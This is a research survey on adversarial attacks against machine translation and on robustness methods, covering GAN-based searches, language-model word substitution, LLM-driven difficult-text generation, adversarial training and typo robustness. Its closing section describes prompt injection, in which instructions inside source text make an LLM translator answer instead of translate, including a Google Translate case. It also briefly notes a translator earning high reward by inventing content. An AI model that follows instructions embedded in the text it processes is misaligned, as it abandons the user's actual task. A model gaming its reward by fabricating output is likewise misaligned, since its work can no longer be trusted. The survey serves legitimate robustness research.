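Wang and colleagues attacked Google, Baidu and Ali Translate in 2025 and compared their attack with PROTES, TransFool and Morpheus. From English to French on Google, TransFool lowered the BLEU score by 21%, while their attack lowered it by 27% when it could try five versions of each sentence. Their largest decrease was 64%, from English to Chinese on Ali Translate. PROTES matched that decrease, but its sentences were less similar to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.67 compared with 0.86 for their attack.

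The evidence for the actor-critic agent therefore comes mainly from the original experiments. Zou and colleagues released software and data with the 2020 conference version, so it should be possible to add the missing baseline, which replaces tokens at random positions with their nearest candidates.

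## Generative models as a source of adversarial sentences

Swapping single tokens can easily produce an unnatural sentence. Since 2017, researchers have also attacked translation systems with generative models, which generate whole sentences or propose words that fit the context. The results usually read better but often differ in meaning from the original.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial example, such as a picture. The discriminator D receives real and artificial examples and estimates the probability that each one is real. With 𝔼 for an average, the two networks compete over one quantity:

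$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real pictures a 0.9 probability of being real and artificial ones 0.2, the quantity is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2) = −0.33. If the generator improves until every picture gets 0.5, the quantity falls to −1.39. The word "adversarial" refers to this contest, which doesn't by itself produce adversarial examples.

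The generator learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator. This works for pictures but not directly for text, because no gradient passes through the choice of a discrete token.

### Searching around a sentence

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh avoid this problem by training the generator and discriminator on lists of numbers instead of words. An encoder compresses a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and a decoder writes a sentence from such a code. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a code, and the discriminator compares these codes with those of real sentences. Another network, the inverter, estimates which 100 numbers would produce a given code.

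The search for an adversarial sentence then has four steps:

1. Encode the original sentence and use the inverter to find its position in the 100-dimensional space.
2. Draw 100 random points no more than 0.01 away from that position.
3. Turn each point into a sentence with the generator and the decoder, and send the sentences to the victim model.
4. If any of them changes the output in the required way, keep the nearest. Otherwise, draw 100 points from the next 0.01 outwards and try again.

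The attacker needs no gradients from the victim model, but the search takes many queries. Finding a sentence at a distance of 0.26 would take about 2,600 queries. A faster version starts with a wide search range and narrows it, taking about a quarter of the time.

The method also works on images. On handwritten digits, it changed pixels around the digit's relevant features instead of adding noise in arbitrary places, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). In a small study by Zhao, Dua and Singh, people found its changes more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time.

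Sentences at nearby points tend to share a form and a topic but not a meaning. For example, the sentences found around "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include "A man is playing an acoustic guitar", "A man is playing an accordion" and "A man is playing with an elephant".

### The translation experiment

Zhao, Dua and Singh trained their networks on English sentences of up to ten words, mostly descriptions of everyday scenes. They then searched for sentences that Google Translate, as it stood on 15 October 2017, would translate badly into German. Besides the sentence about people eating in a living room, they print three examples of dropped verbs:

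| Original | Sentence found by the search | What the German translation means |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people walking down a city street. | A man walking down a street playing. | A man playing along a street. |
| A man looks back while laughing and walking. | A man is laughing walking down the ground. | A man laughs on the floor. |
| She is cooking food while wearing a dress. | She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | She cooks for a wedding. |

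In the last translation, a woman dressed for a wedding becomes one who is catering for it. Zhao, Dua and Singh conclude that Google's system often dropped English verb forms ending in "-ing". But they don't report how many sentences they tried or how often the search succeeded, so the only evidence for "often" is a handful of examples. "Walking down the ground" is also odd English, which may have contributed to the error.

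They give figures only for other tasks. One was textual entailment, another name for natural language inference:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance to the adversarial sentence | Rated grammatical | Rated similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

The ratings are rough because they come from a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four answers to each question. Still, the search had to go further to fool the better classifier, and the sentences it found resembled the originals less. Stronger translation systems would probably have the same effect.

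### Does a change of meaning matter?

Zou and colleagues object that sentences sampled this way change in meaning, while translation requires strict equivalence. Their example of an undesirable perturbation comes from this line of work and changes two men on a street corner into two men playing frisbee in a park.

The objection is decisive against attacks scored against the original sentence's reference translation. But Zhao, Dua and Singh judge each translation against the new sentence, so "She cooks for a wedding" is wrong whatever the original sentence said. A developer who wants to know which ordinary sentences a system gets wrong needs natural wording more than faithfulness to the original.

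The original sentence loses most of its value as a control when the generated sentence describes a different scene. If an edit preserves the meaning and the translation gets worse, the edit caused the decline. But a bad translation of a sentence with a different meaning shows only that the system mistranslates that sentence, and translating many ordinary captions might reveal the same fault. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that large changes can move an example into a different class, and point out that other attacks have the same problem.

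### Three jobs for a discriminator

Researchers have used discriminators in translation for quite different purposes:

| | Zhao, Dua and Singh | Zou and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the discriminator receives | the code of a sentence | a source sentence and a reference | a source sentence and a translation |
| What it learns to tell apart | real and generated codes | unedited and edited pairs | human and machine translations |
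| Which network it helps to train | the sentence generator | the attacking agent | the translation system |
| Intended result | natural sentences | edits that still fit the reference | translations like a person's |

The sentence about the elephant is natural enough to satisfy the first discriminator, but it clearly doesn't match a reference about a guitar.

In *Adversarial Neural Machine Translation*, Wu and colleagues get around the missing gradient with REINFORCE. If the discriminator gives a machine translation y′ of the source x the probability D(x, y′) of being human, the translation system receives the reward

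$$-\log\bigl(1-D(x,y')\bigr)$$

A translation with a probability of 0.2 receives a reward of 0.22, and one with 0.8 receives 1.61. The discriminator builds a grid in which each cell combines the embeddings of one source word and one target word, then detects patterns in three-by-three blocks of cells. It therefore compares individual words directly, whereas Zou and colleagues' discriminator averages over each sentence first.

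Wu and colleagues found the training much more stable when half the batches used the ordinary loss. Their English-French system scored 31.91 BLEU, while the same architecture scored 29.97 with ordinary training only.

Some work on language models that translate now includes a similar contest. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to translate colloquial video subtitles, using a reward model that could tell a stronger system's translations from the original model's 99.5% of the time. The reward rose throughout training, but GPT-4o judged that the translations first approached the stronger system's in quality and then fell behind again. The model also sometimes earned high rewards by inventing content. *RIVAL* therefore retrains the reward model in every round on the translator's latest output, much as a generative adversarial network keeps updating its discriminator.

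### Words proposed by a language model

An attacker who wants to change only a few words can use a language model to draw up the candidate set. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, do this with a method called AdvGen. It picks source positions at random, usually a quarter of them. At each position, a language model uses the words on both sides to list the ten most probable words, and AdvGen removes the original word from the list. It then chooses the candidate x whose direction from the original word xᵢ best matches the gradient gᵢ of the translation loss:

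$$x'_i=\arg\max_{x\in C_i}\ \cos\bigl(e(x)-e(x_i),\,g_i\bigr)$$

The cosine does not depend on distance, but the gradient search formula does. In the toy vocabulary, that formula led to "hot" being replaced with "Jerusalem". The cosine is slightly higher for "cold" (0.93) than for "Jerusalem" (0.92), so "cold" would be selected instead. A language model would also be unlikely to propose "Jerusalem" after "the water is".

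Cheng and colleagues say that the language model also helps to keep the meaning similar. This is doubtful, because the model sees only the surrounding words, and opposites often fit the same context. They treat a change from 他 ("he") to 她 ("she") as minor. In their example, the system correctly translated the original sentence as "he is a handicapped person", but translated the changed sentence as "one of her handicapped people". The changed sentence refers to a woman, so the original reference translation is now wrong by one word, but the system's new translation is also clearly wrong.

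A language model can also filter substitutes chosen by embedding similarity. To test their systems, Cheng and colleagues replaced words with others that had similar embeddings, made 100 versions of each sentence, and kept the one that a language model rated best. With 15% of the words replaced, an ordinary Chinese-English Transformer fell from 44.59 to 35.71 BLEU. Some of that loss must come from replacements that changed the meaning. But in one sentence on relations between China and Russia, 密切 was replaced with 紧密, which also means "close", and the Transformer's translation no longer named either country.

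### Changing the reference as well

AdvGen's purpose is to produce extra training data, and it pairs each altered source with the old reference. If a replacement reverses the meaning, the pair teaches the system a wrong translation. Lai and colleagues instead use two masked language models, which learn by filling gaps in text, to change the source and the reference together:

1. Find out which phrase of the reference corresponds to each phrase of the source.
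2. Hide a source phrase and have the first model fill the gap.
3. Choose the replacement that does the most damage to the round-trip translation.
4. Hide the matching phrase in the reference. The second model, trained on sentence pairs, fills this gap with the new source sentence in view.
5. Repeat until 20% of the source phrases are new.

In their experiments, the first model supplies only its most probable phrase for each gap, so the search determines where to make a change but not how to word it.

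The sentence in which they replaced "support" with "oppose" allows a comparison with the other methods. 我们坚决拥护政府处理这一事件所采取的措施 means "We resolutely support the measures taken by the government in handling this incident". The candidates for 拥护 ("support") in the first two rows are illustrations, and the last row is Lai and colleagues' actual result:

| Method | How it selects candidates | Possible replacements | Reference |
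|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | distance from 拥护, whatever the sentence | 支持 ("support"), 反对 ("oppose"), 爱戴 ("revere") | still "support" |
| AdvGen | probability in this sentence | 支持 ("support"), 反对 ("oppose"), 执行 ("carry out") | still "support" |
| Masked language models | probability in this sentence | 反对 ("oppose") | now "oppose" |

A language model should reject 爱戴, which Chinese speakers use for leaders but not for measures, but it should not reject 反对, since people oppose measures as readily as they support them. Only the third method keeps the sentence pair correct after the change to 反对. In another pair, it changed China to Russia in both languages. When it replaced one Chinese word for "good" with a synonym, it left the English word "satisfactory" unchanged.

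The method replaces only the matching phrase in the reference, so errors can remain elsewhere. For example, a new subject may require different pronouns or verb endings later in the sentence, and the method won't change these.

Lai and colleagues also tested how an ordinary English-German Transformer coped with random replacements of both kinds. On unaltered text it scored 27.94 BLEU. The round-trip scores compare each altered sentence with its own reconstruction:

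| Words replaced | Neighbours, old reference | Masked models, updated reference | Neighbours, round trip | Masked models, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.65 | 25.52 | 20.56 | 23.62 |
| 20% | 17.40 | 22.68 | 18.40 | 23.23 |
| 30% | 14.45 | 20.07 | 16.53 | 22.13 |

At 30%, the neighbours lowered the system's score by 13.5 points and the paired replacements by 7.9. The neighbours also did worse on the round trip, which doesn't use a reference, so an outdated reference can't be the whole explanation. Sentences with neighbour replacements therefore seem harder to translate, perhaps because the new words fit their context poorly.

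### Large language models as writers

Large language models can now write or revise a whole text to make it hard to translate. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) defines a text's difficulty by the expected quality of its translations, which doesn't require comparing the text with an original sentence. Zouhar and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial example" for a minimal change to a sentence that is otherwise easy to translate. By that definition, most texts generated or revised this way aren't adversarial examples, but developers can also use them to find a system's weaknesses.

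Zouhar and colleagues first observed seven translation specialists looking for faults in a system. When they found a small error, six of the seven usually kept editing the same input to provoke a larger one. Their method, MT-breaker, has Gemini 2.5 Pro edit an input in the same way for ten steps, showing it each new translation. MT-breaker then uses quality estimation to select the version with the worst translation.

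The experiment in 2025 used 100 English texts, five target languages and four victim models: Google Translate, Gemma 3 and two versions of Gemini Flash. Two automatic judges scored the translations from 0 to 100, and a language model rated how natural the English was:

| Texts | Quality according to Gemini | Quality according to MetricX | Naturalness | Different topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 89.78 | 87.25 | 92.91 | 247 |
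| Written from scratch, hardest of ten | 73.94 | 72.87 | 54.15 | 131 |
| MT-breaker, starting from an original | 67.52 | 76.81 | 82.71 | 262 |
| MT-breaker, starting from nothing | 45.35 | 57.88 | 29.80 | 148 |

Starting from nothing gave by far the hardest texts, but also the least natural. The judges disagree about whether revising an original produces harder texts than writing ten from scratch and keeping the hardest, but the revised texts are clearly more natural and more varied. In one case, "we're doing stalls and slow flight" became "we're doing stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes". To a pilot, "attitude" means the angle of the aircraft, so a system that translates it as a state of mind gets the sentence wrong.

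Showing Gemini the quality score after each step didn't help. Zouhar and colleagues think the model then spent most of its steps on the hardest version so far, even if that was a dead end.

Zouhar and colleagues also had professionals produce Czech and German translations of the texts written against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Annotators found little difference in quality between the human translations and Gemini's, and they marked some of the texts written from scratch as untranslatable. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the texts themselves rather than from a weakness specific to machines. Zouhar and colleagues suggest this may be because the language model imitates online discussions of difficult translation, most of which concern human translators.

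The added difficulty only partly carried over to other systems. Texts revised to target Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its average score from 89.2 to 77.4, but lowered that of Gemini 2.0 Flash only from 89.9 to 83.4. The actor-critic agents, by contrast, did about as much damage to the architecture they hadn't trained on as to the one they had. MT-breaker adapts each text to the victim's mistakes and doesn't use references that could go out of date. Because the texts are harder for the system they target, Zouhar and colleagues advise against ranking several systems on one such set. They recommend attacking each system separately and comparing the worst results.

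Without feedback, a smaller language model may just write more elaborate prose. Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter by Zogaj and colleagues made texts a third longer and their syntax more complex, but didn't lower estimated translation quality. After training, it lowered it with texts slightly shorter than the originals and with shorter words, so long sentences and rare vocabulary are evidently not the only way to make a text harder to translate.

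A lower automatic score doesn't always mean a worse translation, as an experiment by Kalikman and colleagues in 2026 demonstrates. They compared their gradient search with simpler methods, including a language model told to replace exactly two words. Thirteen people rated the English texts and their translations by the system NLLB on a scale from 1 to 5, using 25 original texts:

| Texts | xCOMET | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation quality |
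|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Automatic paraphrases | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by a language model | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Gradient search, whole words only | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Gradient search, then a search for fluency | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The language model's replacements lowered xCOMET by 0.07, but people rated the translations no worse than those of the originals. Only the gradient searches lowered the human ratings, and that drop is uncertain because the margins of error are about 0.3. The gradient searches also damaged the English. In one altered text, certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes, which NLLB translated into German as a statement that the methods are not helpful. Kalikman and colleagues count this as an error, but it is hard to say what a correct translation would be.

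*M-GATE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 English sentences for testing translation into 29 languages. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted sentences around known translation problems, and experts reviewed every draft. The experts replaced sentences that looked plausible but were ungrammatical, and others that forced incompatible senses of a word together. They also found sentences without enough context to establish the intended reading, and some where the model had misdescribed the difficulty.

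## What has made translation systems more robust

Typing errors that ruined translations in 2017 do much less harm to more recent systems. There are two main explanations. Developers can train a system on altered sentences until it learns to translate them, a method called adversarial training. Models and their training data have also grown enormously, for reasons that had little to do with robustness.

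### Training on altered sentences

In ordinary training, the loss for a source sentence x with reference y is −log P(y | x). Adversarial training adds an altered sentence x′ and pairs it with the same reference:

$$L(x,y)=-(1-\alpha)\log P(y\mid x)-\alpha\log P(y\mid x')$$

With α = 0 this is ordinary training, and with α = 1 the system learns only from altered sentences.

Michel and colleagues used this mixed loss on recurrent systems with whole-word tokens. At every training step, gradient search changed three words in each sentence. It chose all three at once instead of one after another, which kept the training time below twice the usual length. Some systems learned from letter swaps and others from unrestricted word replacements. Michel and colleagues then attacked all of them with letter swaps. Each cell gives the results for translation from Czech, German and French into English:

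| Altered sentences in training | α | chrF on clean text | Relative decrease under letter swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.2 / 49.3 / 55.7 | 24.1 / 24.9 / 23.6 |
| Letter swaps | 0.5 | 44.6 / 49.1 / 55.9 | 20.4 / 20.2 / 16.1 |
| Letter swaps | 1 | 43.7 / 48.9 / 55.6 | 16.5 / 17.2 / 15.7 |
| Any word | 0.5 | 43.7 / 48.6 / 55.6 | 26.5 / 27.3 / 24.9 |
| Any word | 1 | 41.4 / 46.2 / 53.4 | 26.0 / 26.2 / 25.7 |

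Training only on letter swaps reduced the damage by about a third and lowered scores on clean text by less than half a point, while training on unrestricted replacements made the systems slightly more fragile. With α = 1, unrestricted replacements also lowered scores on clean text by two to three points. Michel and colleagues attribute this drop to false sentence pairs, such as one where the French has "construisant" ("building") and the English has "why".

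The success of training on letter swaps may not extend to subword systems. Whole-word systems discard most misspelled words, so this training may mainly have taught them to predict missing words from context.

Zou and colleagues used their trained agent to make an altered copy of each of the 1.3 million sentences in their Chinese-English training data. They mixed the copies with the originals and continued training their subword Transformer, with these results in BLEU:

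| Test sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.06 | 43.60 |
| Altered by the agent | 35.48 | 40.31 |
| Talks from another collection | 11.27 | 11.73 |

The attack lowered the system's score by 8.58 points before the extra training and by 3.29 points after it. But this was a fairly easy test, because Zou and colleagues attacked the improved system with the old agent. A new agent trained against the improved system might have found other weaknesses.

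The agent always picks a token's nearest candidate, so many of the substitutions in the test had already occurred in training. From these substitutions, a system can usefully learn that 五 and 5 are interchangeable. But if "hot" is the nearest candidate for "cold", it can also learn to translate "hot" as "cold". Both lessons raise its score on attacked sentences when the original references are used.

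The talks weren't in the training data, so the gain on them suggests a more general improvement. However, the gain is only 0.46 points, and Zou and colleagues don't compare it with the effect of the same amount of extra training on unaltered text.

### Altering the decoder's input as well

Cheng and colleagues also used AdvGen on the target side. There it replaces some of the earlier reference words from which the decoder learns to predict the next one, preferring words that are linked by attention to altered source words. The decoder must still predict the original reference. With z′ for the altered decoder input, the additional loss is

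$$L_{\text{robust}}=-\log P(y\mid x',z')$$

This teaches the decoder to recover after a wrong word.

On Chinese-English text in which 15% of the words had been replaced with embedding neighbours, the method raised the score from 35.71 to 39.89 BLEU. More than half of this gain was a general improvement, since the score on unaltered text also rose, from 44.59 to 46.95. The replacements lowered the ordinary system's score by 20% and the retrained system's by 15%. In training, a language model had proposed the replacements instead, so some of the robustness carried over from one kind of replacement to another.

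On clean text, altering the decoder's input helped more than altering the source. The system scored 45.08 BLEU with neither change, 45.23 with only the source altered, and 46.26 with only the decoder's input altered. Cheng and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on altered text, so it is unclear which change made the system more robust.

More data had a similar effect on clean text. Cheng and colleagues had a system translate 1.2 million additional English sentences into Chinese and trained on the resulting pairs. This raised the score to 46.39 without any adversarial examples.

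### Do the gains carry over to other errors?

Lai and colleagues trained one Transformer with letter swaps and another with their own sentence pairs, in which masked language models change the source and the reference together. They then tested both on five kinds of noise, each applied to 10%, 20% and 30% of the words. These are the average BLEU scores:

| Noise in the test | Chinese-English: ordinary / letter swaps / paired changes | English-German: ordinary / letter swaps / paired changes |
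|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 26.70 / 26.77 / 28.43 | 14.29 / 14.29 / 14.51 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 33.08 / 33.55 / 34.82 | 17.22 / 16.24 / 17.26 |
| Repeated words | 39.16 / 39.65 / 41.07 | 26.29 / 25.90 / 26.48 |
| Embedding neighbours, old reference | 29.86 / 30.18 / 30.56 | 17.83 / 17.94 / 17.69 |
| Masked-model replacements, new reference | 19.03 / 18.61 / 20.32 | 22.76 / 22.52 / 23.49 |

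(For repeated words, Lai and colleagues print an English-German average of 25.96 for the ordinary system, but their three separate scores give 26.29.)

Training on letter swaps gave almost no protection against the other errors. The score rose or fell by less than half a point in nine of the ten comparisons, and fell by almost a point in the tenth, which used English-German text with neighbouring words swapped.

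The paired changes helped more, but unevenly. In Chinese-to-English translation, they raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points on noisy text and 0.8 on clean text. In English-to-German translation, they raised the clean-text score by 0.4 points, with a larger gain only on masked-model noise, which closely resembles the training pairs.

Scores against a reference may understate the benefit, since no system can translate words deleted from the source. Lai and colleagues therefore also tested round-trip translation, where the paired changes raised scores by 1.3 to 4.3 points. They don't report round-trip scores for clean text, so part of this gain may again be a general improvement.

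Training on adversarial examples also raised an English-French system's score from 35.02 to 36.36 BLEU on real online text with typos, grammatical errors and mixed languages. Training with random phrase replacements in both languages, without searching for harmful ones, raised it to 35.64, so nearly half the gain didn't depend on the examples being adversarial.

Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether artificial noise in training helps with natural errors, according to Peters and Martins.

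### What retraining changes inside the encoder

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, examined how encoders handle grammatical errors. They took European Parliament speeches and, where possible, inserted one error per sentence: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a singular noun in place of a plural or the reverse. They studied OPUS, a family of small systems for single language pairs, and three multilingual systems (M2M100, mBART and NLLB).

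They compared each original system with one version retrained on clean speeches and another retrained on speeches with errors. The experiment by Zou and colleagues had no version retrained on clean text as a control. In English-to-Spanish translation, wrong articles lowered the original NLLB's score by 0.74 COMET points. The version retrained on clean text still lost 0.68 points, while the version retrained on errors lost 0.01, so the added robustness came from the errors. Training on errors did not measurably lower quality on clean text, where the two retrained versions scored within 0.01 points of each other.

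To find out how this works, Issam and colleagues made three measurements in each layer of the encoder:

1. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a word's vector whether the word was wrong. It generally became more accurate through the first half of the layers. In the later layers of the systems retrained on errors, its accuracy fell.
2. They measured the distance between the vectors for wrong words and those for the correct words. This distance mostly shrank from layer to layer, and in the retrained systems it nearly vanished.
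3. They switched off attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different words, one at a time. This identified the heads that move a wrong word towards its correct form. The retrained systems relied on these heads more, especially in deeper layers.

Issam and colleagues conclude that the encoder first detects the error and then corrects it. The shrinking distance alone would be weak evidence, because two words in the same sentence may become more alike just from sharing a context. But the distance shrank much further in the systems retrained on errors, and the classifier had more trouble finding the errors there, as one would expect if the encoder had corrected them.

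Retraining only the encoder worked almost as well as retraining the whole system, but retraining only the decoder did not. For this kind of error, robustness seems to depend mainly on how the system represents the source text.

Noun errors can also change a sentence's meaning while leaving it grammatical. If "I saw the dogs" becomes "I saw the dog" but keeps its old reference translation, a system trained on that pair learns to ignore whether the noun is singular or plural. These errors were also much harder for the classifier to detect in English than in French, where articles and adjectives usually show the number.

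### Larger models without special training

Peters and Martins compared translation systems of very different sizes in a study first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. The OPUS systems have between 74 and 235 million parameters. NLLB has 3.3 billion and covers 202 languages. Tower, a language model adapted to translate between ten languages, has 7 billion. The size of the fourth system, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, is unknown. The developers of NLLB and Tower, both large open systems, had used no technique designed for robustness.

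They added four kinds of typing error to the same test text: two neighbouring letters swapped, a letter dropped, a letter doubled, or a letter replaced with one from an adjacent key. These are the English-German results, with each COMET-slope giving the estimated loss if every word had an error:

| | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET on clean text | 84.61 | 87.82 | 88.21 | 88.52 |
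| Slope, swapped letters | −73.61 | −22.45 | −19.42 | −3.89 |
| Slope, dropped letters | −69.40 | −22.13 | −18.42 | −6.59 |
| Slope, doubled letters | −56.35 | −3.73 | −3.21 | −1.14 |
| Slope, adjacent keys | −74.13 | −26.20 | −28.64 | −8.19 |

If one word in ten had swapped letters, OPUS would lose about seven points and GPT-3.5 less than half a point. Better translation in general can't explain this difference, because all four systems scored between 87.7 and 88.8 on clean text from English to French, while their slopes for swapped letters ranged from −71.02 to −4.46.

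Peters and Martins repeated the tests in eight directions, translating between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese. OPUS had the steepest loss in all 32 combinations of direction and error type, and GPT-3.5 had the smallest in 31. But GPT-3.5 was still fragile when translating from Korean to English, with a slope of −20.89 for swapped keystrokes, compared with slopes between −4 and −7 for the other languages into English.

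### Size, tokens or data?

OPUS is the smallest system in this comparison and the only one built for single language pairs, so either difference might explain its weakness. Peters and Martins therefore tested three more multilingual systems on English-French text with swapped letters. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the one with 3.3 billion. M2M, which has 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS. A version of NLLB with 600 million parameters fell between M2M and the larger NLLB models.

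Neither size nor the number of languages is therefore enough by itself. Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

The way systems split words into tokens doesn't explain the ranking either. Errors on adjacent keys increased the average number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. That difference is modest, given that GPT-3.5's slope is one-ninth as steep as OPUS's. In Korean, noise changed Tower's token sequences less than any other system's, but Tower still lost more quality than NLLB when translating Korean text with swapped letters into English.

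Training data is the most plausible remaining candidate. Text from the web contains many real typos, and a model trained on enough of it may learn to handle them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. Its program, MulTypo, imitates human typing by using each language's keyboard layout, putting more errors in longer words, and swapping two letters only if different hands type them. English readers found an average of 10.0 out of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with 4.8 when the program ignored the keyboard. Language models also performed better on the realistic typos, possibly because their training data contained similar ones.

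### Messages from social media

Differences between systems were much smaller on real posts than on text full of artificial errors. Peters and Martins tested the four systems on MTNT, the collection of Reddit posts, and trained OPUS and NLLB further on posts from the same collection:

| COMET on MTNT | English-French | French-English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 80.07 |
| OPUS, trained on posts | 79.37 | 81.67 |
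| NLLB | 79.20 | 80.70 |
| NLLB, trained on posts | 80.85 | 82.60 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 82.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 84.72 |

On these posts, small OPUS systems trained on a little relevant data outperformed an NLLB model at least 14 times their size that had received no such training. The posts contain few misspellings, however, so OPUS may have learned more about slang and subject matter than about errors.

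The experiment with hand-corrected posts better isolates the effect of the errors. From English to German, non-standard spelling lowered estimated translation quality by 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. The four systems ranked in the same order from English to Spanish and in both reverse directions.

### Correcting the source first

A developer can also correct the text before translating it, without changing the translation system. Peters and Martins compared two programs that do this for English. JamSpell is a fast spelling checker that checks only three words at a time, and mT5 is a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters that they trained to correct whole sentences.

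Correcting typos before translation helped OPUS, the weakest system, most. When at least half the words had errors, correction with mT5 improved its English-French translations by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction. On clean text, mT5 never lowered scores by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never by more than half a point. Correction is therefore a low-risk way to help a fragile system when the input is full of typos, but it adds little to a robust one.

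Correction lowered every system's average score on Reddit posts, but the effect varied a lot between sentences. With Tower as the translator, correction with mT5 improved 29.2% of the English-French translations and made 34.5% worse. Choosing the best of the uncorrected version and the two corrected ones for each sentence would have raised Tower's score from 80.65 to 81.59, but that choice requires a reference translation, which a user doesn't have.

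### Random errors and deliberate attacks

Peters and Martins measured the average harm from random typing errors. An attacker looks for the most harmful change, which may be far worse than the average one. A nearly flat slope therefore doesn't show that a system can withstand an attack.

Issam and colleagues provide a rare comparison on this point. Besides single errors, they used Morpheus, an attack that changes the endings of nouns, verbs and adjectives, choosing the forms that lower BLEU most. It needs only the system's translations, not its gradients. The table gives the loss in COMET points before and after retraining the encoder on sentences with such errors:

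| Direction | OPUS | OPUS, retrained | NLLB | NLLB, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Spanish | 4.25 | 0.50 | 3.40 | 0.19 |
| French-Spanish | 3.55 | 0.52 | 2.81 | 0.30 |
| English-German | 4.71 | 0.75 | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| English-Italian | 4.69 | 0.48 | 3.17 | 0.33 |
| English-Dutch | 4.68 | 0.58 | 2.87 | 0.15 |

NLLB lost 30% less than OPUS on average across the five directions. Peters and Martins had found a 70% smaller loss with random letter swaps from English to German. The larger system's advantage thus looks much smaller against errors chosen for the harm they do. The kind of error may also reduce this advantage, because a wrong ending usually leaves a real word that even a small system has learned.

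Retraining removed almost 90% of the damage in both systems, so against this attack it mattered far more than the choice between OPUS and NLLB. But the systems were retrained for the same attack used in the test, and Issam and colleagues don't say whether they ran the search again on the retrained systems. The results with letter swaps suggest that this protection may not extend to a different attack.

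Large systems are also vulnerable when the input is audio. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks on Seamless, a large multilingual speech translation system. Small computed changes to the audio made Seamless produce translations close to a meaning the attacker had chosen, in any target language. Audio, like images, can be changed by much smaller amounts than text can.

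### Large language models as translators

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open language models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on translation and four other tasks. They put typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. Performance fell in all three families, and fell further with more typos. Larger models generally did better but still lost quality. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make the models more robust. Further training to follow instructions improved results on clean text but sometimes made the models more sensitive to typos.

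These results don't contradict those of Peters and Martins, who also found that Tower and GPT-3.5 lost some quality. A system can be far more robust than OPUS and still make more mistakes on text with typos than on clean text. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested are also small by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about the largest commercial ones.

Translation from English held up better than translation into English, and the slopes for swapped letters follow the same pattern. Tower's slopes were between −17 and −20 from English and between −26 and −29 into English. GPT-3.5 was also more robust from English in all four language pairs, but OPUS showed the opposite pattern. Language models learn from far more English than other text, so they may be better at reading misspelled English.

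There is less evidence on word substitution. MT-breaker, the attack by Zouhar and colleagues, lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash but could change the meaning of the text, so it doesn't show how synonym substitutions affect that translator. Wang and colleagues attacked Google Translate with word substitutions in 2025, but probably before Google moved the service to its Gemini models late that year.

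### Instructions hidden in the source text

Language models have also introduced a weakness that earlier translation systems didn't have, called prompt injection. A developer who uses a language model as a translator typically puts the source text in the same prompt as the instruction to translate it, and the model may follow instructions in the text instead of translating them. A system trained only on sentences paired with their translations has never learned to follow instructions, so it would normally just translate them.

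Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) extend their earlier prompt injection test in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*. The earlier version placed an instruction before a question, telling the model to ignore the translation task and answer the question. The new suite covers every language pair in the WMT 2024 general translation task and adds other forms of the attack.

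These inputs avoid the dispute over meaning, because the correct output is simply a translation of everything in the source, including the instruction.

In February 2026, users found that Google Translate could follow instructions in a text instead of translating them. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026) gives an example with a Chinese question, "Do you think you are conscious?", followed by a line in English asking for the answer in parentheses. Google Translate translated the question, added "(Yes)" and left out the English line.

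The failure didn't occur every time. One commenter on the post could reproduce it only with automatic language detection on. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* attributes the problem to the switch to Gemini. Consistent with this, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the service's new Advanced mode sometimes followed such instructions, and that returning to Classic mode prevented it.
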